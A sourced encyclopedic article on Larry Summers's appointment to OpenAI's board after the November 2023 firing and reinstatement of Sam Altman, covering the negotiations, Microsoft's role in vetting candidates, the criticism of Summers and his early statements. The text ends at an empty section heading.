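# Larry Summers's appointment to the OpenAI board in November 2023

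## OpenAI, the firing of Sam Altman, and who Larry Summers was

Larry Summers is an American economist who was US Treasury secretary under President Clinton and later president of Harvard University. Late on 21 November 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that he would join its board. The announcement came at the end of a five-day crisis in which the existing board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to take him back. Summers became one of three members of what OpenAI called its "initial board". The others were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who chaired it, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on from the board that had fired Altman. Summers resigned in November 2025.

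### A nonprofit in control of a business

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

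That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, benefits all of humanity. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes OpenAI on whom the directors served: "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision had financial consequences because Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

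Microsoft was the largest investor, with about $13 billion committed. Fan and Nguyen put the total at $13.75 billion, starting with $1 billion in 2019, much of it in cloud computing rather than cash. Microsoft had no seat on the board, though an investor of that size in an ordinary start-up would expect one, along with a say in who ran the company. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quotes Karen Brenner of New York University's business school, who said the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". Brenner added that the people who supply the capital still "have a lot to say", whatever the governance documents provide. Microsoft also supplied the computers that OpenAI's systems ran on.

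Firing a chief executive was well within the board's powers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's directors, and that they may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which accused them of abandoning the charitable mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but on this point he was describing conventional nonprofit practice. (OpenAI has since changed the structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.)

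In March 2019 the nonprofit board had eight members. By November 2023 it had six:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

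Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to fire Altman. In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, posted online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### The five days

On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced the board's decision to fire Altman. The directors wrote that a review had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in doing their job. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was removed as chairman and was to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. Its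 chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a short statement that evening that the company was committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team".

By Saturday there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had made the first approach. He opposed the idea, recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and said the talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He also said that OpenAI's executives told the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled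 Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That position was at least arguable, because the board's duty was to humanity rather than to the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right, but that his own answer at the time was "definitely" no.

On Sunday 19 November Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters for talks, while Murati pushed to rehire him and Brockman. That night the board instead replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. The offer gave other OpenAI staff somewhere to go if they walked out, with the same boss and a very large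 budget.

On Monday, employees threatened in an open letter to the board to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They accused the directors of lacking "the competence to oversee OpenAI", according to the text that Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Summers's name was not in the letter. Hetzner and Ivanova counted more than 500 signatures out of about 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other totals, such as 670 of 700, are probably from earlier in the day.

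Sutskever was one of the signatories. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on Monday, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. Staff had spent the weekend pressing him to change sides. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing, and that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His reversal left three directors opposed to nearly the whole workforce.

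Investors were exploring legal action, but their position was weak because they had no vote on who sat on the board. Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in governance whether or not Altman went back. As of Monday the three remaining directors still refused to resign and were prepared to see how many employees would carry out their threat to quit. Late that night, Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, told staff that the two sides were discussing "mutually acceptable options" and would resume talks in the morning. By Tuesday 21 November both sides had accepted that Altman's return would require a new board, but they had not yet agreed on who would sit on it.

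### What the former board held against Altman

The public learned the directors' reasons only later. Toner gave hers in a May 2024 interview, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She also said that he had lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She denied that any technical breakthrough had frightened the board into acting.

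The trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026 added sworn testimony. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described much the same pattern, as well as complaints the board had received from senior managers. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

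Sutskever acknowledged that most or all of the screenshots in the 52-page memo came from Murati. He did not check her accounts with the other people they concerned because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience. Murati's own testimony agrees with the memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. But she was the memo's main source, so her testimony is only limited corroboration. Toner's and McCauley's accounts are more independent, because part of their complaint was about what Altman had told, or failed to tell, the board itself. None of this was public in November 2023. The new directors therefore inherited an unexplained firing, which the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed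 on their behalf.

### Summers's career

Summers came from economics and government. He won the John Bates Clark Medal, one of the most prestigious prizes in economics, and an uncle on each side of his family had won the Nobel prize in the subject. After serving in the Clinton Treasury, he became president of Harvard, and under President Obama he directed the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Obama also considered him for chair of the Federal Reserve. In November 2023 he was teaching at Harvard and was a paid contributor to Bloomberg Television.

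Summers also had business ties. Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023) lists seats on the boards of Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, and Skillsoft, a software company. Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming'*, adds Doma, a property technology firm. Summers had also advised Andreessen Horowitz since 2011. It is one of Silicon Valley's most powerful venture capital firms and, as Confino points out, an investor in OpenAI. Of his business ties, this one is the hardest to reconcile with a board that was supposed to put humanity ahead of investors, though it may not have mattered much. Bloomberg noted that he had played no public part in the firm's recent investments, and neither Bloomberg nor Confino reported that he had any share in its OpenAI stake.

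Summers's record had many critics. Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* described his push at the Treasury in the 1990s to deregulate financial derivatives, which later played a central role in the 2008 crisis. It also covered interest-rate bets that cost Harvard $1 billion and a 2005 speech, for which he apologised, suggesting that men could vastly outnumber women among those with the greatest aptitude for science. The article mentioned his reported friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and that his name appeared in the flight logs of Epstein's private jet, so the connection was public knowledge when he joined OpenAI.

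### What he had said about AI

Summers had written about automation for years, nearly always about its effect on jobs. In March 2017, Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin dismissed the idea that AI would replace American workers within the next 50 to 100 years. Summers (2017) replied in the Washington Post with *The robots are coming, whether Trump's Treasury secretary admits it or not*. (Bloomberg's profile misdates this column to 2018.) In Axios' *Summers*, an interview about automation and the middle class, he argued that technology had been reducing the demand for labour for 40 years. He cited the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, which had risen from 5% in 1968 to 15% at the time of the interview.

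ChatGPT convinced Summers that AI would matter more than he had thought. In December 2022, a month after its release, he said on Bloomberg Television that it could be the "most important general purpose technology since the wheel or fire". In April 2023 he said it was "coming for the cognitive class". He expected it to take over doctors' work of hearing symptoms and making diagnoses before it changed the work of nurses, and to affect financial traders before salespeople. Earlier machines had mostly displaced people in routine jobs, but this one threatened "the people who write articles and their friends", which he thought explained part of the alarm about it.

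At Stanford that spring, he said that AI would ultimately bring "very large benefits" and that he would rather people look to the future than try to preserve the past.

The Bloomberg and Confino profiles, both published within a day of Summers's appointment, contain almost nothing from him on AI safety, in the sense of keeping powerful systems under human control and preventing their misuse. Bloomberg found that his few comments on AI had centred on labour, and the remarks Confino collected are about jobs and economic gains. The closest thing to a warning about danger is his 2018 prediction, reported by Bloomberg, of economic catastrophe if the United States "loses its lead" in biotechnology and AI to China, which is if anything an argument for moving faster. Summers spoke in public often and may well have mentioned safety elsewhere, but he was clearly not known for it. Toner, by contrast,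 had joined the board in 2021 with a stated focus on safety and the long-term risks of AI. Rosie Campbell, who was working at OpenAI during the crisis and later served on one of its safety teams, testified in 2026 that the change had concerned her because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

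## How Summers was chosen in November 2023

The former board wanted new directors who could control Altman, and on Saturday 18 November it suggested Taylor, who quickly won everyone's approval and helped the two sides negotiate. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's republication of a December 2023 New York Times article, gives this account. By Sunday the directors had agreed in principle to step down but were refusing to do so officially, and were vetting possible successors, Fortune (2023) reported that day.

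The other seats were harder to fill. On Sunday Altman's side suggested candidates including Penny Pritzker, a commerce secretary under Obama, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware, but the two sides could not agree. They also argued over whether Altman should get his own board seat back and whether a law firm should review his leadership. The talks failed that evening, and the board appointed Shear.

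### Who proposed him

According to the Times, D'Angelo suggested Summers when he and Altman spoke on Tuesday 21 November to break the deadlock, and Altman liked the idea. Summers then talked from his home near Boston with D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others. They asked for his views on AI and management, and he asked them about the turmoil at OpenAI.

The Times interviewed more than 25 people with knowledge of the crisis, but it does not say which of them supplied this detail. Altman exchanged text messages with Microsoft's executives the same day, and these became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reported from a redacted copy of the thread that Nadella already had Summers's name when he asked Altman who would be on the board, and wanted to know whether that was "still the plan". This fits the Times's account if D'Angelo and Altman spoke early on Tuesday, but Summers's name may have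 come up sooner.

GeekWire describes the final group of three as Altman's proposal. Altman did propose that group to Microsoft, but this doesn't mean that Summers was his idea.

The Times also reports that adding Summers pushed Altman to give up his demand for a board seat and accept an independent investigation. Confino, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Altman's request for a seat was rejected. Both reports are probably right, in that the directors refused and Altman stopped insisting once he knew who else would be on the board.

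### The text thread of 21 November

The thread began with Altman, Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella later added Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. The first public version of the thread blacked out the names of people considered but not chosen. Most of these names came out in 2026, when Nadella testified at the trial and GeekWire reported on a newly unredacted copy.

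Altman first asked to talk, saying he had "a positive update, ish". He later wrote that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five, and that Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Nadella asked whether this meant Summers, one other person "and you three". Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and that the other places were "still up in air". "You three" seems to include Altman, which would mean the plan still had him on the board at that point.

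Altman then asked whether Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, would be acceptable. Nadella wrote "No", and Scott wrote "Strong strong no." Altman's side had suggested her to the former board two days earlier.

Microsoft's executives went on to offer names of their own:

| Candidate | Background | Raised by | Response in the thread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Gordon | Games executive and venture capitalist, 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott | Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection |
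| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | None reported |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | None reported |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television, Netflix director | Smith | None reported; Smith called her "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith | Scott: "Very reasonable" |

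Scott called Belinda Johnson, a former chief operating officer of Airbnb, "great", and Nadella liked the message. Scott also suggested six other people:

- Amy Rao, who co-chaired the campaign group Human Rights Watch
- Emilie Choi, president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- Julia Hartz, co-founder of Eventbrite
- Ciporra Herman, a former finance executive at Facebook
- Maynard Webb, former chief executive of LiveOps
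- Jeff Weiner, former chief executive of LinkedIn

Scott offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, but added that he was "not really serious". Nadella gave the offer a thumbs-down.

Most of these people had run companies or parts of companies, and none was known for work on AI safety. Ten of the 13 outsiders, counting Greene, were women. The discussion did not affect who joined that night, because the plan shrank from five seats to three.

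Altman next proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing. Smith called the idea "too risky a proposition". "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, describing Summers as smart "but so mercurial".

Smith's worry makes sense because two of the three directors would be enough to fire Altman again, and D'Angelo had already voted to do it once. If Taylor supported Altman and D'Angelo did not, Summers would have the deciding vote. On a board of five that included Altman, Summers's vote would have mattered much less.

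Altman did not dispute Smith's description of Summers. He wrote that he would accept the arrangement "given my conversations with him" and the position they were in, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this … can you guys live with it?" It isn't clear whether "bullshit" referred to Summers's deciding vote. The loss of Altman's own seat and the investigation are at least as likely. The message is noticeably less warm than the Times's report that Altman "liked the idea" of Summers.

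Nadella replied, "Can I call Larry tonight?" and Altman gave him the number. Altman later thanked the group for their "partnership and trust" and said he was excited to get to "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". OpenAI announced the deal that night. Nadella posted that Microsoft was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board" and did not mention Smith's doubts.

### Who had the power to appoint him

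Taylor and Summers later described their appointment differently. After Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI in The Economist in 2024, the two men replied in the same magazine, writing of "being asked by the former board (including Ms Toner and Ms McCauley)" to serve. They were partly making a debating point by reminding readers that their critics had helped appoint them. Their account also seems hard to reconcile with a thread in which Altman clears names with Microsoft.

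Both accounts can be true. Altman was no longer a director and investors had never had a vote, so Summers could not join the board unless the sitting directors agreed to hand it over. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had told Altman's side on Sunday that they were open to his return if everyone could agree on new members. But inviting new members would have achieved little if Altman had refused to work under them, because nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Altman could therefore reject a candidate, and so could Microsoft for as long as Altman wanted its approval.

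The former directors negotiated from a weak position but still won concessions. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* agreed that they had handled the firing terribly, but credited them with getting a new governance structure. Altman and Brockman were off the board, while D'Angelo stayed and would help fill the remaining seats. Confino, by contrast, wrote that Altman had "secured a more favorable board". The new board was certainly more favourable to Altman than the one that had fired him. But if the Times is right about D'Angelo, one of the directors who fired Altman had suggested Summers, who then got the deciding vote on Altman's future over the objection of Microsoft's president.

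### How much Microsoft decided

Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over a nonprofit board in which it had no formal role. The point mattered because Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust. GeekWire took a similar view before the trial, when it called the redacted messages "something closer to a shadow veto".

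Nadella disputed this on the stand. According to GeekWire's trial report, he said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions because they wanted his input, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He acknowledged objecting to Greene and Gordon, saying both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. That commercial reason helps Musk's argument, but it was not purely selfish, because OpenAI also competed with Google and might reasonably have worried about a director with close ties there.

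Nadella was right that the board was formally free to ignore him. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". Its 2019 investment did give it approval rights over some major decisions, but those that GeekWire lists concern OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

Ignoring Microsoft would have been risky for the directors because it was prepared to hire most of OpenAI's workforce. By Saturday night it had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and had papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. It estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the unvested shares they would lose. Nadella testified that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for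 the staff to go to a competitor.

The thread is much weaker evidence that Microsoft chose Summers. When Altman told Nadella that Summers was confirmed, none of the Microsoft executives had yet given an opinion of him in the thread. Smith later opposed him there, and Summers still got the seat. Altman did ask whether Microsoft could accept the arrangement, which suggests that a firm no from Nadella might have stopped the appointment, but Nadella did not give one.

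The record is also one-sided. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his claims, and a conversation between Altman and Microsoft can't show what the former directors said to one another or to Summers.

Musk's lawyer also asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to ensure that OpenAI did not blow up. He called the former board's handling of the firing "amateur city". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he tried and failed to get reasons from the directors, and came away thinking there might have been some "jealousies". The Times reports that he phoned D'Angelo on the day of the firing to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no and otherwise spoke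 in generalities.

This was a reasonable diagnosis of the crisis, given how little the directors had told him. It is less convincing as an account of what the new board would need, because after the crisis the board would still have to make sure that a potentially dangerous technology benefited humanity.

### Why Summers

OpenAI named Summers in its announcement without explaining why it had chosen him. The company said it was still working to "figure out the details", Bloomberg reported. Summers declined to tell Axios why he had joined, how long he meant to stay or what he hoped to achieve.

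The people involved left only a few clues about why Summers was chosen. According to the Times, Summers said during the talks that he wanted to be sure he could play the role of a broker. This was his condition for joining, and it may also be why the others wanted him. Altman mentioned talking with Summers but not what they discussed. In the messages GeekWire quotes, nobody mentions Summers's contacts in Washington or on Wall Street.

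Journalists offered their own reasons for the choice. Lopez's CNN article, *Economist Larry Summers joins the board of OpenAI*, cited his leadership experience in politics, on corporate boards and at Harvard. Axios wrote that companies sought him out for his reputation as an economist and his network in politics and finance. Confino noted that he was revered in Washington, but called him "not an obvious choice" for the leading company in AI. Two years later, Fortune (2025) still called him a "marquee appointment".

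These explanations are plausible, though no participant is on record as giving Washington experience as the reason for picking Summers. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, was already investigating OpenAI's data collection, and a former Treasury secretary could be useful to a company under investigation. Altman's side had also suggested Pritzker, so it was evidently open to a former member of a Democratic cabinet.

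His distance from the two camps probably mattered more, because both Altman and a director who had fired him had to agree on who took the seat. Summers had no known part in the quarrel at OpenAI. He had not worked there, and he did not belong to the effective altruist community, which the Times associated with Toner and with fears that AI could destroy humanity. He did have ties to the technology industry. He had advised Andreessen Horowitz and several start-ups, and had been on the board of the online lender LendingClub. Bloomberg called him a name "not often associated with Silicon Valley", though Axios found that he had become very popular there.

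### Objections to Summers

Critics responded almost immediately. Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group that had researched Summers's corporate ties. He said in a statement reported by Common Dreams that there was "no greater indication that OpenAI is unserious about the interests of humanity" than Summers's appointment. He expected AI under such leadership to be bad for everyone except the richest.

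Nomi Prins, an economist and journalist, placed Summers at the top of the list of those responsible for the 2008 financial crisis because he had opposed stricter rules for derivatives. She called him "a dustbin for deregulation and recklessness". Of the objections to Summers, this is the most relevant to OpenAI, because its nonprofit board existed to hold back a profitable technology when necessary, and Summers was best known for opposing stricter rules in the one comparable case he had faced in government.

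Prins also brought up Summers's 2005 remarks about women in science and asked whether someone who had made them should be steering AI "with human consideration".

Summers's advisory work gives some support to Hauser's complaint about cryptocurrency. Axios reports that he advised Digital Currency Group, a cryptocurrency company, and praised it for building a platform that could help digital currencies "reach mass adoption". The authorities later charged the company and its founder with defrauding more than 230,000 investors of over $1 billion. Axios does not suggest that Summers knew of any fraud, but the episode reflects poorly on his judgement of new technology companies, which was part of what OpenAI needed from him.

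Others shared Smith's worry about Summers's temperament. Axios quoted John Cassidy of The New Yorker, who wrote in 2010 that Summers thought himself intellectually superior to most of Obama's cabinet and "ninety per cent of the Harvard faculty".

His lack of AI expertise drew milder comment. Confino wrote that he might not have Altman's "technical know-how", but thought both men believed AI would heavily influence the future. Common Dreams, in an otherwise hostile article, reported that Summers had told Bloomberg Television in 2022 that the AI revolution brought "opportunities and threats" and that there was "no assurance at all" of progressive results. These remarks complicate Hauser's picture of him because they show some caution about AI, though they don't show that he knew how to oversee an AI company.

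Axios judged Summers to be "very smart, often wrong, and never in doubt". The case it presented for him was mostly that powerful people kept asking for his advice. President Biden consulted him, and Citigroup and Nasdaq paid him as a consultant. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid him $5.2 million in 2008 for working one day a week. This is decent evidence that he was useful to governments and companies, particularly on economics and finance. But it does not rebut Prins's point about regulation, and several of the examples come from the industry she accused him of protecting.

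## What Summers said on joining and what the new board promised

OpenAI announced the deal late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, but Summers did not become a director that night. The statement reprinted in Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) described only an "agreement in principle" on a "new initial board". The handover came eight days later, on Wednesday 29 November, when OpenAI published messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Taylor (2023) posted about his letter on X at 5:07 pm Pacific time. Thirteen minutes later Toner (2023) wrote there that she had "officially resigned" that day. (It was already 30 November in Europe, which is why some accounts give the later date.)

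At first the three directors seemed to have a narrow job. SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) cites a source who told The Verge that the initial board's only purpose was to vet and appoint a board of up to nine people, who would then "reset the governance of OpenAI". Platformer likewise reported that the three would appoint up to six new members. According to the messages of 29 November, however, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would also work on the governance themselves.

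### The messages of 29 November

In the messages from Altman and Taylor, Altman named three immediate priorities for OpenAI. He would work with Murati on research and safety, and with other executives on products and customers. The remaining priority belonged to the directors, who had three tasks:

- building out "a board of diverse perspectives"
- improving the governance structure
- overseeing an independent review of "recent events"

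Taylor's message gave more detail on the same tasks. He wanted directors whose experience ran "from technology to safety to policy". He presented the review as part of stabilising the organisation and said an independent committee of the board would oversee it. He also wrote that the board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft.

Taylor wrote that the governance changes should let "users, customers, employees, partners, and community members" trust that OpenAI would "continue to thrive". This is an odd aim for a board whose duty was to humanity, since a company can thrive while neglecting its mission. Taylor mentioned the mission several times elsewhere, so this may just be loose drafting, but it was his only explanation of the governance reform's purpose.

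Taylor also wrote that the board was "thrilled" to have Altman, Murati and Brockman back leading the company. Altman thanked Summers and Taylor, along with Hurd and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, for having "put their lives on hold" to help. The warmth is understandable, since nearly all of the company's employees had just threatened to quit. But it meant that the review would begin after Altman had returned to his job and the board's chairman had publicly welcomed him back.

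Taylor added on X that he had a "full plate of commitments" and intended to step away once the "transitional tasks" were done, leaving oversight to his colleagues. Summers did not announce a plan to step away.

### What the messages left open

Neither message set a deadline. Metz (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that Taylor didn't say how many directors the board would add. In an update on 8 December, Taylor announced that he and Summers made up the review committee and had hired WilmerHale. He promised an "effective and timely" review but gave no end date.

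He did not promise to publish the findings either. BGR's *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him* assumed that the board would release the conclusions, while Platformer had warned in late November that there was no guarantee it would. In *OpenAI: Altman Returns* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted stronger wording from Taylor on the review. He thought the wording Taylor used made it more likely that the new board would not get a true explanation, or would not share one. Toner described "a full independent review to determine the best next steps", which implies that the findings could have consequences. Taylor didn't say in his message what would happen if WilmerHale concluded that the former board had been right.

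The promise to "enhance the governance structure" could have meant limiting the board's freedom to act alone or, almost the opposite, giving it more control over management. The first would have addressed an objection Metz noted from critics, that the board could remove the chief executive without consulting investors. The second would have addressed the concern of Toner, who wrote that the firing had been about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company".

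The Verge asked Altman whether the nonprofit's control of the company would change. He left that to the directors and said designing a good structure was "not a one week question". Mowshowitz considered this reasonable but thought the eventual reform could be a rubber stamp.

The board might have been unable to remove Altman even with a better structure. Mowshowitz quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from the crisis that the board "*can't* fire him". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, disagreed. He argued that the staff had refused to follow a board that gave them no good reasons, and that nobody knew how they would have responded to good ones. Bensinger's reading fits the evidence better, since the former board never explained its case to the staff in any detail. Mowshowitz did not expect Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to fire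 Altman, but predicted that they would handle it very differently if they did.

The messages were vaguest on safety oversight. Altman put safety work under himself and Murati, and Taylor named safety as one area of expertise the board should have. Neither explained who would report risks to the directors, or whether the directors would review a new model before its release. A message to staff on the board's first day was unlikely to contain such rules, but Campbell's worry about the new directors' lack of safety experience already applied, and the only remedy in the messages was future appointments.

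### Microsoft's observer seat

The observer seat let Microsoft's representative attend board meetings and see confidential information, but not vote on matters such as the choice of directors, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who advised Kevin Scott, took the seat around the turn of the year.

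Microsoft's executives had disagreed about whether to take any seat. Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*, report that some feared attracting regulators, but the company decided it was more important to watch over its partner and protect its investment. The fear was justified, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said on 8 December that it was gathering information on whether the partnership threatened competition, and the US Federal Trade Commission was making preliminary inquiries. Germany's competition authority had already found that the investment would give Microsoft a "material competitive influence" over OpenAI, but it held off because OpenAI did little business in Germany.

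Smith responded that "the only thing that has changed" was the addition of a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the observer gave Microsoft no "governing authority or control". Both statements were accurate about votes, but the seat also gave Microsoft the kind of information it had lacked in November, when it was caught by surprise. Bass and Nylen noted that competition authorities might object to this extra information even if Microsoft had no right to influence decisions. The seat also let OpenAI's largest investor listen while Summers and his colleagues worked out how independent of investors the board should be.

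Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), Microsoft credited the new board with "significant progress" and said the observer role was no longer necessary. Axios pointed out that leaving also removed a possible sticking point with antitrust regulators. A source told Axios that OpenAI no longer planned to have any observers, only a week after Bloomberg had reported that Apple's Phil Schiller would get a similar seat. Antitrust concerns were probably a large part of the reason Microsoft left, since its confidence in the board would not explain why Apple lost its place too.

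### What Summers said in December

In his first statement as a director, two short paragraphs on X, Summers said he was "excited and honored" to join and called OpenAI's mission "extraordinarily important". He listed the first steps as building "an exceptional board, enhancing governance procedures and supporting the remarkable OpenAI community". Mowshowitz, who reproduces the statement, judged that it had "exactly zero content". Summers did not mention the review, although he would soon be one of the two directors in charge of it.

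Summers said a little more on Friday 1 December on *Wall Street Week*, a Bloomberg Television programme. Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology 'Extraordinarily Important'* (2023) reports that he wanted OpenAI to operate as a "corporation with a conscience" and said it had to be ready to cooperate with "key government officials" on regulation, national security and the development of technology. Asked whether he had a plan for governing the company safely, he answered, "I've been on the job two days." His onboarding packet was due that weekend.

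That was a fair answer, since nobody could have expected him to settle the question by then. The rest of what he said committed him to fairly little. Plenty of ordinary companies would say they have a conscience, and the OpenAI board's duty already went further than that. Cooperation with government could mean many things, from warning officials about a dangerous model to supplying the military. Summers didn't say whether he would support new laws that OpenAI opposed.

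His fullest remarks came on 12 December, in a conference call with alumni of Harvard's school of public policy (Harvard Kennedy School, 2023). He declined to discuss events at OpenAI because he was still making his way through his "onboarding packet", and said there would be limits on what he could properly say even if he knew more. He did, however, discuss AI as something other than a threat to jobs, and said he was glad to "play some role in assuring that it's pushed forward in a safe way".

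Summers was unsure whether AI was a once-in-a-decade or a once-in-a-millennium development. He expected it, like most new technologies, to take longer to arrive than people think and then spread faster than they thought possible. Electricity took a long time to raise productivity, he said, and self-driving cars had been "two years away for the last 10". But he also compared AI with the industrial revolution, which had changed families and cities and created the need for social insurance.

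The last caller, asking about AI "but not OpenAI", wanted to know how to balance safety with the speed needed to compete, including with China. Summers replied, "Carefully, thoughtfully, with many eyes on it." He wanted decision-makers to consider worst cases and their own cognitive biases, and to learn from the regulation of nuclear power and genetics. He said they also had to be rigorous about the alternatives, because overly strict rules could drive the work to places with no rules and make the world less safe. He wanted international cooperation to start early because competition between countries could cause "races to the bottom", as it had in banking.

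Summers then brought up OpenAI himself, calling it "a prudent step" to have a structure in which the strongest incentives were not all about maximising profit. But he said this gave government no excuse for "abdicating from its responsibility".

This answer is better than one would expect from Prins's criticism of him. Opponents of regulation, including in finance, often argue that strict rules drive business elsewhere, but Summers used that argument to call for international cooperation rather than for leaving companies alone. He also rejected the idea that a well-designed company could regulate itself.

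In his answer, Summers said much less about what he would do as a director. One of his three tasks was to improve OpenAI's structure. He praised a central feature of that structure but did not say whether the nonprofit should stay in control, or what he would do if a profitable product seemed unsafe.

### Criticism of the initial board

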